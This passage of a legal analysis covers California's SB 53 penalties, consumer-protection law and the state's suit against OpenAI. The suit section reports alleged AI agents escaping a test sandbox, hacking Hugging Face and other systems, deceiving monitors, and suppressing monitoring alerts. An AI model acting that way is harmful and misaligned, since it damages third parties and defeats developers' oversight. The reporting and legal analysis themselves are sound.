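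Counting violations by user makes sense for biometric privacy, because a company that scans a million faces without permission has wronged a million people. But a developer owes its risk summary to the state, and it has failed to send one document whether its model has a thousand users or 100 million. Counting by user would make the penalty depend on the model's popularity. It would also produce no penalty for a model used only internally, which may be the most dangerous one the developer has.

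The Texas settlements are a poor guide to what SB 53 penalties will be, mainly because counting violations by user doesn't suit disclosure duties. To reach $1.4 billion at $1 million each, California would need 1,400 violations, all of the greatest severity.

### When a penalty becomes unconstitutional

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and California's constitution has a similar rule. California courts weigh how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what penalties similar statutes allow, and whether the defendant can pay. Appeal judges accept the trial judge's findings of fact but decide for themselves whether the fine is excessive.

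Johnson & Johnson lost on this test, although its penalty may have been the largest that any published California decision had upheld under the two consumer laws. The court found the company extremely culpable and the harm to patients severe, and the penalty was less than half a per cent of the company's net worth. But a federal law on medical devices limited comparable penalties to $1 million, and the court accepted that this limit suggested the penalty was excessive, if the limit was relevant at all.

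The company also argued that it had no fair warning of so large a penalty. The court answered that the $2,500 cap had been public for decades and that the high total resulted from the company's own repeated conduct. A developer facing the first SB 53 penalty could more fairly argue that no court had explained how to count violations, but it would still have known about the $1 million cap.

A smaller penalty can fail the test. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a $17,300 penalty was excessive. The law charged landlords $100 a day for cutting off a tenant's utilities to force the tenant out, and the charge was mandatory and could grow without limit. SB 53 avoids that problem by letting the judge adjust each penalty to the severity of the violation. Counting each day as a separate violation would bring the problem back on a larger scale, since the same 173 days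 at $1 million a day would total $173 million.

A developer might also object that the attorney general knew about a breach and waited for the count to rise. Overstock complained that officials had taken three years to sue while its daily penalties accumulated. The appeals court rejected the argument because the company had not raised it at trial, and added that Overstock had known about the investigation since 2007, had negotiated a tolling agreement to delay the lawsuit, and had continued the same practices. A developer that signs such an agreement should therefore fix the problem at once, because the agreement also shows that it knew what it might owe.

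In New York's leading recent dispute, Attorney General Letitia James sued Donald Trump and his company under Section 63(12) for inflating the value of his properties in statements to banks and insurers. In February 2024 a trial judge ordered the defendants to pay about $464 million, including interest. The order was for disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, and Section 63(12) sets no cap on it. In August 2025 a state appeals court threw out the whole payment but kept restrictions on how the defendants could do business.

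The lead opinion called the award an excessive fine because the harm did not justify paying the state nearly half a billion dollars. The five judges were divided, and no majority agreed on whether the trial judge's finding of fraud was sound. James appealed to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court. That court may have ruled since, so the status of the appeal is worth checking before relying on the excessive-fine ruling.

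A frontier developer would cite the Trump ruling if it had broken a disclosure duty and nobody had been hurt. The argument would be weak against a RAISE Act penalty, because the legislature set the cap and the sums are small for these companies. Even the $16 million in the worked example is less than 3.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any large frontier developer. The argument would be much stronger if James used Section 63(12) to demand all the profits from a model the developer had released without a promised test.

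### Reaching $1 million at $2,500 a violation

The UCL has a far lower cap per violation than SB 53 but allows violations to be counted more flexibly. At $2,500 each, 400 UCL violations equal the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. If the same conduct also violates the False Advertising Law, 200 violations are enough, because penalties under the two laws are cumulative. New York's deceptive-practices law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so 200 violations at that maximum would match the RAISE Act's cap for a first violation.

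If a court counts customers, the number of violations could easily exceed 400. A developer that emails a false safety claim to 10,000 California subscribers could face a maximum UCL penalty of $25 million for a statement that might be a single SB 53 violation. The email resembles the targeted brochures in the mesh case more than it resembles a newspaper advertisement. A false passage in a system card on a public website would be harder for the state to use, because the state would have to estimate how many people read it. The late incident report has no audience, so a UCL claim based on it might yield only one violation and a $2,500 penalty.

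The developer could also argue that a very large UCL penalty is excessive because SB 53, a similar statute under the excessive-fines test, sets a maximum of $1 million for even the worst single violation. In the mesh case, a lower cap in a related law did not prevent a larger penalty, but the state had proved grave injuries to patients and years of deliberate concealment.

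## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the use of broader consumer-protection laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's experimental AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both evading a developer's control and carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. Yet Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which has much lower penalties than SB 53, and under long-standing public nuisance law. Press accounts of the suit mention no SB 53 claim.

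### The attack and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

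Bonta had opened an investigation by 6 September, when Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed a Politico report about it. Later in September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The exact day is unclear. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that he made the subpoena public on 1 October, which is probably why IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October.

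### What the state alleges

The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes but deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

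The UCL claim covers those allegedly misleading promises and the agents' unauthorised access to outside systems. For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

He also describes incidents in which agents allegedly got into code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, identifies one target as an Australian government health statistics portal. That intrusion happened in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

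OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 has become the most quoted figure in the case. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like similar attacks. But IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent ignoring an instruction inside the sandbox.

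Bonta wants injunctions, restitution, disgorgement and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

### OpenAI's reply

Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, according to Myrow. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

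That last argument could hurt OpenAI on liability, because if every lab knew that agents might escape, the company will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The argument is stronger against the remedy, since an order binding only OpenAI would let its rivals keep testing as before.

No court has ruled on the allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to answer a complaint or file a demurrer, an objection that the claims fail even if the alleged facts are true. OpenAI's deadline is therefore mid-December at the earliest.

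### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

Bonta does not appear to be seeking SB 53 penalties. In the complaint's caption, his lawyers cite only the UCL and Civil Code section 3494, on public nuisance. By comparison, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), filed against the streaming service Sling TV, lists both the UCL and a specific privacy statute in its caption. Bonta also requests $2,500 per violation, which matches the UCL rather than SB 53's cap of $1 million.

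Bonta may be using SB 53 inside the UCL claim, by treating a breach of it as an "unlawful" business practice, but this is unconfirmed. A caption need not list laws that a plaintiff borrows in this way. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But the same allegation could instead support the claim that OpenAI's public promises were misleading.

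### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

SB 53 requires a report only for four kinds of incident, and most of what happened at OpenAI fits none of them.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems; no reported injury | No |
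| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | More than 80 admitted losses of control; no reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported harm near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Almost certainly not |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Agents escaped a sandbox, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors | Arguable |

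OpenAI could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents to the state, as long as nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company in the way the fourth category requires.

That fourth category has three parts, the first of which is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. An agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, but one that disguises its activity so that OpenAI's monitors overlook it probably has. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but that sentence is about the models in general and does not tie the deception to July.

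The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that everything that happened in July began in a test. But if that test measured the models' hacking ability, it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception should not apply.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company would be good evidence of that. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company could still argue that a break-in at one software platform falls far short of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

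OpenAI had discovered the July attack by 21 July, so if the attack was a reportable incident, OpenAI had to report it by 5 August. A public announcement would not have met that requirement. Because these reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

A later episode seems to fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such interference with monitoring is part of the definition. If the agents did this by deception, outside a test, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had a duty to report it to the state.

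### Safety promises and broken commitments

SB 53's ban on false statements looks easier to apply than its incident rules. OpenAI's alleged assurances were about containing models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own, so a court could readily treat them as statements about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI might reply that it was describing ordinary computer security, or that it reasonably believed its sandboxes were secure. The second defence would be weaker for statements made after its staff noticed agents escaping. SB 53 does not cover statements made before 2026.

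Bonta could also try to prove that OpenAI violated its frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The July attack closely matches that risk. But Bonta would need to identify a specific commitment that OpenAI failed to keep, and much of the wording on safeguards in its Frontier Governance Framework gives the company discretion. The "internal policies" in the complaint may also be separate from the framework. Breaking a rule in an unpublished engineering manual would not violate SB 53 unless OpenAI had promised in its framework to follow that manual.

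OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for a model it had never released, but it did have to send the state periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI wrote a summary that described the sandbox as secure, that description could be a false statement.

### Why Bonta may have left SB 53 out

Bonta's reported remarks do not explain his choice of statute, so the reasons can only be inferred. He wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53's penalty section does not provide for injunctions. That explains why he used the UCL but not why he apparently left out SB 53. UCL remedies are generally cumulative, so he could have sued under both.

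A lack of evidence explains more of Bonta's reliance on consumer-protection law. To prove that OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework, he would need the company's test records, and he says OpenAI has not supplied detailed information even about its known incidents. He could, however, draft a deception claim largely from OpenAI's public promises and the published reports on the attack.

He may also have wanted to keep SB 53 out of a difficult first case. A developer facing the first penalty under SB 53 would have reason to challenge the act itself, and a ruling against the act could weaken the state's position with every other developer. The UCL, by contrast, has decades of precedent.

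Bonta can still add an SB 53 claim. California lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without the court's permission early in the case, and later with the court's permission. If the one-year limit applies, he has until July 2027 to seek penalties for a breach that occurred during the attack, but only until March 2027 for a false statement made in March 2026. Documents from OpenAI could provide the evidence before those deadlines.

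### What the broader laws add

The UCL and nuisance law let Bonta argue that the testing itself was too dangerous, which he cannot do under SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his summary of the rule at a press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". SB 53 contains no such rule, but if Bonta wins, a judge will have imposed one, at least on OpenAI.

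An injunction is probably the most valuable remedy in the case. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Ho also expected the exchange of evidence to produce a fuller account of what happened, but Myrow noted that the public may not get it if the parties settle before trial.

The UCL's four-year statute of limitations also lets Bonta rely on assurances made before SB 53 existed, and he does not have to prove how much computing power OpenAI used to train an experimental model.

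The penalties could be small. If a court counted 80 incidents and penalised both defendants for each, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than half the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. Counting each of the 700 agents instead would raise the maximum to $3.5 million. The total would be large only if the court counted customers who had received misleading promises.

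Restitution and disgorgement could bring in more. A 2023 law, AB 1366, lets the attorney general seek disgorgement in UCL cases, but Bonta would have to link particular profits to the unsafe testing. An unreleased model has no sales, so he might have to show that the tests helped OpenAI build a product it later sold, or that its safety promises attracted paying customers.

### What the state must prove under the UCL

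The UCL forbids business practices that are fraudulent, unfair or unlawful, and any one of the three is enough.

To prove a fraudulent practice, Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer believed the statements. If OpenAI said its sandboxes were under constant oversight while agents were leaving them unnoticed, he has a good case.

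Bonta says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him show that it could foresee this one. But OpenAI can use the same warnings to argue that it did not mislead the public about the danger. Bonta therefore needs to identify specific, dated promises about containment rather than rely on a general impression that OpenAI claimed to be safe.

To prove an unlawful practice, the attorney general must show that OpenAI broke another law. California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, is an obvious candidate, but most of its offences require a person to act "knowingly". OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until days afterwards. A judge would have to decide whether knowing that agents might break into other systems is enough, or whether to attribute the agents' actions to the company. A public nuisance is also unlawful, so winning the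 nuisance claim could support the unlawful-practice claim.

Unfairness is the least predictable of the three, because California's appeal courts use different tests in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Testing dangerous models is useful because it shows developers what a model can do before they release it, so the argument would be about whether OpenAI could have run the same tests more safely. Other courts require the practice to offend a public policy found in a specific law. SB 53 could supply that policy even if OpenAI had not breached the statute, because the legislature plainly wanted developers to manage the risk of models evading control.

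OpenAI could try to use SB 53 as a defense. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. OpenAI might argue that lawmakers considered frontier AI, chose disclosure over safety standards, and left testing methods to developers. But the court said that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. No provision of SB 53 permits a developer to test models in an insecure sandbox, and the act preserves remedies under existing law, so the argument will probably fail. It might still make a judge cautious about writing detailed technical rules that the legislature declined to write.

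### Public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean air or a clear road. Under California law, it must affect a considerable number of people at the same time, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court can order the person responsible to abate the nuisance, or remove the danger. Nuisance law does not require Bonta to prove that OpenAI lied.

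States have tried to extend public nuisance law well beyond smoke and blocked roads, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims by several local governments against opioid makers, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

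In one respect, OpenAI's case is closer to a traditional nuisance than the paint and drug cases are. The paint and drug companies sold products that other people then used, so they could argue that they no longer controlled the danger. OpenAI was running the tests itself, which makes it more like a factory whose chemicals leak into a river.

Bonta will have more trouble showing that the danger affects a considerable number of people. The July attack hit one company, although many developers use its platform. He argues more broadly that any computer connected to the internet could be next, and mentions power grids, hospitals and banks. Courts can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they usually want evidence that the harm is likely. The details of the 80 incidents could matter most here. They would support his case if thirty were attempts to break into outside systems, but not if those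 thirty were agents ignoring a time limit.

The nuisance theory is untested against AI developers, and Bonta could obtain an injunction without it if he wins under the UCL. He may have included it because a judge could reject the deception claim and still find the testing dangerous.

### Private suits over the same conduct

When he uses the UCL, the attorney general also loses the control over enforcement that SB 53 gives him. A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, seven weeks before Bonta did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

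On 12 November four more nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a UCL suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general.

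These groups still have to show that they lost money or property. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) may help them. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending its own resources to counter an unfair practice that threatens its mission, though it cannot count the cost of the lawsuit. If the nonprofits meet the requirement, a judge could order changes at five developers, rather than only the one in Bonta's case.

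### New York's equivalents

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, could bring a similar case without waiting for the RAISE Act.

| Law | What she must prove | What she can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Law section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business | Injunction, restitution, damages and disgorgement | No civil penalty of its own |
| General Business Law section 349, as widened by the FAIR Business Practices Act | A deceptive, unfair or abusive business practice | Injunction, restitution and up to $5,000 per violation | Little case law on unfair and abusive practices |
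| SHIELD Act | Failure to protect New Yorkers' private information reasonably, or to notify them of a breach | Injunction and up to $5,000 per violation for poor security; up to $20 per missed notice, capped at $250,000 | Covers only certain personal data |

Section 63(12) is the closest match to the UCL. It defines fraud broadly enough to include misleading statements made without intent to deceive, and its ban on illegality lets James sue over violations of other laws. From January 2027 those laws should include the RAISE Act, so she could seek a court order requiring a developer to follow its own framework. Losing control of a model is not in itself fraudulent or illegal, so eighty losses of control would help meet the requirement of repeated misconduct only if each also involved fraud or illegality.

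The FAIR Business Practices Act, in force since February 2026, fills part of that gap. Section 349 previously covered only deceptive practices, but the attorney general can now also sue over unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack through a flaw that nobody knew about, and James does not have to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers. She could therefore challenge unsafe testing directly, as Bonta has done, without relying on nuisance law.

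She would still need a connection to New York. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, which would help in a case like this one. If agents in a San Francisco data centre attacked only an Australian website, she would have to base her claim on what the developer had told customers in New York.

The SHIELD Act is a poorer fit. Its duties fall on the business that holds the data, so if a developer lost control of its agents and they broke into another company's systems, that company could have to notify its users, but the developer would not. The act would apply to the developer if the agents got into its own customer records, as they might with administrator-level access. Even then, James would have to show that they reached what the act defines as private information, such as an email address and its password.

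## What California's privacy cases show about priorities and pace

Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is faster than his office usually moves. The office's cases under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) are the closest precedent for routine SB 53 enforcement, because the CCPA was also a new technology law based largely on disclosure, and the same office was the first to enforce it.

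The CCPA gives Californians the right to know what personal information a business collects about them and to opt out of its sale. Businesses must explain these rights and provide a working way to use them. The act took effect on 1 January 2020, and the attorney general could enforce it from 1 July. As under SB 53, people affected by most violations cannot sue. The CCPA's main exception is for certain data breaches.

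### Nine settlements in six years

| Date | Company | Alleged conduct | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | Sold customers' data without telling them and ignored opt-out signals from their browsers | $1.2 million |
| February 2024 | DoorDash | Sold customers' data without notice or a chance to opt out | $375,000 |
| June 2024 | Tilting Point | Collected and shared children's data from a SpongeBob game without parental consent | $500,000 |
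| July 2025 | Healthline | Failed to honour opt-outs and shared data that could reveal a reader's illness | $1.55 million |
| October 2025 | Sling TV | Made opting out confusing and protected children's data poorly | $530,000 |
| November 2025 | Jam City | Offered no proper opt-out in any of its 21 mobile apps | $1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | Applied many opt-outs to only one device or streaming service | $2.75 million |
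| May 2026 | General Motors | Secretly sold drivers' location and driving data | $12.75 million |
| October 2026 | Lyft | Offered no opt-out inside its app | $1.8 million |

The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes the General Motors (GM) case as the office's eighth CCPA action. In *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations*, the law firm Hunton counts Lyft as the ninth.

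The office settled no CCPA cases in 2020 or 2021, one in 2022, none in 2023, two in 2024, three in 2025 and three in the first ten months of 2026. The nine penalties total about $22.9 million, and GM's accounts for 56 per cent of that. The median penalty, $1.4 million, is larger than the maximum for one SB 53 violation.

Bonta's largest technology settlement, which is not on the list, is a proposed $17 billion agreement with Meta that he and a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced in August 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The states had sued under general consumer-protection laws and a federal children's privacy law over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. This is some evidence that the office uses broader statutes when it wants large sums or big changes to a product, as it did with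 OpenAI.

### How long the cases took

For six of the nine, there is a public starting point from which to measure.

| Company | Starting point | Settlement | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | Violation notice, June 2021 | August 2022 | 14 months |
| DoorDash | Violation notice, September 2020 | February 2024 | 41 months |
| Sling TV | Industry-wide inquiry, January 2024 | October 2025 | 21 months |
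| Disney | The same inquiry, January 2024 | February 2026 | 25 months |
| General Motors | Press report, March 2024 | May 2026 | 26 months |
| Lyft | Industry-wide inquiry, March 2025 | October 2026 | 19 months |

The median is about 23 months. Comparing that with the four months in the OpenAI case exaggerates the difference, because these periods include the negotiations that led to a settlement, while the OpenAI period ends with a contested lawsuit. Bonta might have been able to sue some of these companies much earlier.

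Even so, none of the six cases finished within the one year that California probably has to seek an SB 53 penalty. If the office negotiated with an AI developer at its usual speed, the deadline could pass before they settled. To avoid that, the office would need to obtain a tolling agreement early, sue before negotiating, or rely on the UCL, which has a four-year limit. It has already combined UCL and CCPA claims against GM and Lyft.

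Contested cases can last far longer. California sued Lyft in 2020 for classifying its drivers as contractors rather than employees, and the parties agreed to settle for $272.5 million only in 2026, according to CBS News' *California, Lyft reach $272.5 million settlement over driver classification dispute*. Voters changed the law for app-based drivers in the meantime. The OpenAI suit started quickly but could still be in court several years from now.

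Even a serious incident does not guarantee a fast response. In December 2021, a hacker used a former employee's login to steal student records from Illuminate Education, a software company. California, Connecticut and New York settled with the company almost four years later, in November 2025, and California received $3.25 million. The allegations closely resemble those that could arise in an SB 53 case. Illuminate was accused of claiming in its privacy policy that its security met or exceeded legal requirements while leaving old accounts active and failing to monitor suspicious logins.

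The Illuminate settlement was also California's first enforcement action under its student-privacy law, according to an office release collected with California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). That law had applied since January 2016, so the state took nearly ten years to enforce it, while the CCPA's first settlement came after 26 months. A law for one kind of technology can evidently go unused for years, even when the attorney general's office is active in the same field.

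### Mostly failures that an outsider could find

In seven of the nine CCPA cases, an investigator could have found a central part of the problem without seeing any company records. Anyone looking for an opt-out in Lyft's app would have found that they had to follow several links from the privacy policy to a web page and log in again. Investigators could have gone through the same menus as any customer of Sling TV or Jam City, and they could have checked Sephora's site by turning on a browser's opt-out signal and watching where the data went.

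In the GM and DoorDash cases, by contrast, customers could not easily see that their data was being sold. GM's privacy policy stated that it did not sell driving or location data. In 2024, the New York Times reported that carmakers were sharing such data with insurers. California's investigation then found that GM had sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers between 2020 and 2024. GM had also ignored its own compliance programme, which required it to tell customers how it would use their data.

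So 78 per cent of the cases concerned failures largely visible from outside, but the two cases about hidden sales produced 57 per cent of the money, nearly all of it from GM. The division between visible and hidden failures is not exact. In the Healthline case, outsiders could test the opt-outs, but the state also objected that the company's dealings with advertisers lacked privacy protections, and it needed internal evidence to show this.

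The office has also concentrated on Californians' right to opt out of the sale of their data. That right was central to most of the settlements, although Californians can also ask a business to show, correct or delete their data. This focus may partly reflect how easily investigators can test an opt-out. It also allowed the office to reuse its legal theory. *Takeaways From The Lyft CCPA $1.8 Million Settlement* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes the Lyft case as largely a continuation of the Disney one. Bonta had argued that Disney must apply an opt-out as widely as it combined a customer's data for advertising. He then argued that Lyft must make opting out as easy as using its app.

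Enforcement of rules that call for more judgement came later. Since 2023 the CCPA has limited how long businesses may keep personal data and what they may use it for, and the GM case was the office's first to enforce the requirement to keep no more data than necessary. DLA Piper (2026) warned against treating that one settlement as a trend and suggested watching whether the next two or three California privacy cases led with the same claim. The Lyft case and the four that the state's separate privacy agency announced in November 2026 were all about opt-outs instead.

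If the office followed the same pattern under SB 53, it would start with a missing framework, a model released without a transparency report, or an unexplained change to a framework, and leave skipped tests and misleading risk summaries until later. But big AI companies may give it few easy cases. They release far fewer models than there are websites and apps run by the thousands of businesses the CCPA covers, and most of these companies already publish system cards. The most likely breaches may therefore be hidden ones, which the office has pursued less often.

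### Sweeps

The office often finds privacy cases through "investigative sweeps." It chooses an industry or practice, writes to many businesses at once, and pursues some of those whose conduct looks unlawful. In January 2026 it wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels about surveillance pricing, the use of a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. It asked about their policies, public disclosures and any pricing experiments.

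Four of the nine settlements, those with Sephora, Sling TV, Disney and Lyft, came from sweeps. The Sling TV and Disney settlements came from the same sweep of streaming services. Other sweeps, including those on loyalty programmes and employees' data, have led to none of the nine. They may still have changed what companies do, since a business that receives a letter can correct its practices before the state sues.

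An SB 53 sweep would need perhaps ten letters. The office could ask every large frontier developer for the date of each internal-use summary it has sent the state, every version of its framework since January 2026, and its reasons for each change. The office would not need an AI specialist to review test logs for any of this. Sending every developer the same questions would make it harder for one to claim that the office had singled it out for its political speech.

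But sweeps are most useful when there are too many companies to watch individually. With so few frontier developers, one lawyer could read every framework and system card without contacting the companies. A sweep would mainly help with the confidential reports, which the Office of Emergency Services may not share.

### Violation notices and the right to cure

The attorney general's office was more active in the early years of the CCPA than the lack of public cases suggests. Until the end of 2022, it had to notify a business of an alleged violation and allow 30 days to fix it, a protection known as a right to cure. In July 2021, after the first year of enforcement, Bonta reported that 75 per cent of the businesses that received notices had done so within the 30 days. Most of those cases never became public lawsuits.

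The first settlement was with Sephora because the company did not fix its violations after receiving a notice. DoorDash stopped selling the data, but the state argued this was not enough because the company could not recover what it had already sold. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that released a model without a promised safety test. Running the test afterwards would not undo the months customers had spent using an untested model.

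Voters abolished the CCPA's guaranteed right to cure through Proposition 24, effective January 2023. SB 53 never included one, so the attorney general can seek a penalty without first giving the developer 30 days to fix the violation. That is a good reason to expect the first SB 53 case to come sooner than the 26 months it took under the CCPA, although the office could still handle a minor breach with a private warning.

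The case of Polaris, a maker of off-road vehicles, shows why a warning may not be enough. Minnesota's attorney general sent Polaris a warning letter about its opt-outs in November 2025. The company said it had fixed the problems, but later tests found more errors, according to Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026). A regulator can retest a website in minutes, but California would need an AI developer's records or an expert's help to confirm that the developer had repaired its internal monitoring.

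### A second agency brings many of the smaller cases

Since 2023 the attorney general has shared CCPA enforcement with the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, which Proposition 24 created. CalPrivacy can impose fines itself instead of asking a court for them.

Its output is much higher. Between late July 2025 and late August 2026, its board issued decisions against at least 13 companies, according to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*, while the attorney general announced four CCPA settlements. Nine of the 13 companies had faced claims only under the Delete Act, a separate law that regulates data brokers, so the two figures are not measuring quite the same work. But in ten days of November 2026, CalPrivacy announced CCPA penalties against four more companies:

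- FedEx, $2.975 million;
- Hertz, $1.55 million;
- Polaris, $910,986;
- Filson, a clothing company, $217,987, which the agency had reduced because of its limited ability to pay.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026) notes that two of the companies cooperated and made corrections but still had to pay.

CalPrivacy also has tools that SB 53 gives to no one, such as formal privacy audits. It began its first in July 2026, of large gig-economy platforms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53 has no second enforcer like CalPrivacy, so a late incident report would draw no SB 53 penalty if the attorney general ignored it.

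CalPrivacy's effect on the attorney general's own caseload is less clear. The agency may take cases he would otherwise have brought. If so, his nine settlements understate what his office would do alone. But he settled more CCPA cases after the agency began issuing fines than before. Cooley (2026) concluded from the Disney case that he had not ceded his role or lost interest.

Four district attorneys joined the GM case, and the Los Angeles city attorney joined the Tilting Point case. In a frontier AI case, local prosecutors could bring a UCL claim alongside the attorney general and contribute staff to a long investigation.

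### Why the number of companies matters so much

The CCPA applies to many thousands of businesses, while SB 53's penalties apply to a handful of developers. If the CCPA covered only 10,000 companies, nine settlements in a little over six years would give the average company about a one in 7,000 chance of a settlement each year. At that rate, six frontier developers would produce one SB 53 case roughly every 1,200 years.

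That is a poor forecast. An office responsible for thousands of companies has to ignore most violations, but it can follow six developers individually, and watchdog groups such as The Midas Project already read their documents closely. The number of cases the office can handle in a year is a better guide. Even with thousands of possible CCPA defendants, it has completed at most three settlements in a year, so regular SB 53 cases every few months seem very unlikely.

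The small number of developers also changes the bargaining. A privacy violation can affect every customer, and CalPrivacy found that Polaris committed at least five violations each time an opted-out customer visited its website. Because penalties can add up this quickly, companies have good reason to settle. If GM's sales involved 200,000 Californians, one $2,500 violation for each would have totaled $500 million. The actual penalty was about 2.5 per cent of that, or $64 a person.

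The maximum penalty in an SB 53 case over one missing report is $1 million, so the state cannot threaten a huge penalty and then settle for much less. A developer might pay to end the case, but it could also afford to fight if it thought the precedent would be damaging. The cost of an investigation may put more pressure on it than the fine. In IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, privacy lawyer Daniel Goldberg said Disney's penalty was small compared with the cost of responding to the investigation and coming into compliance.

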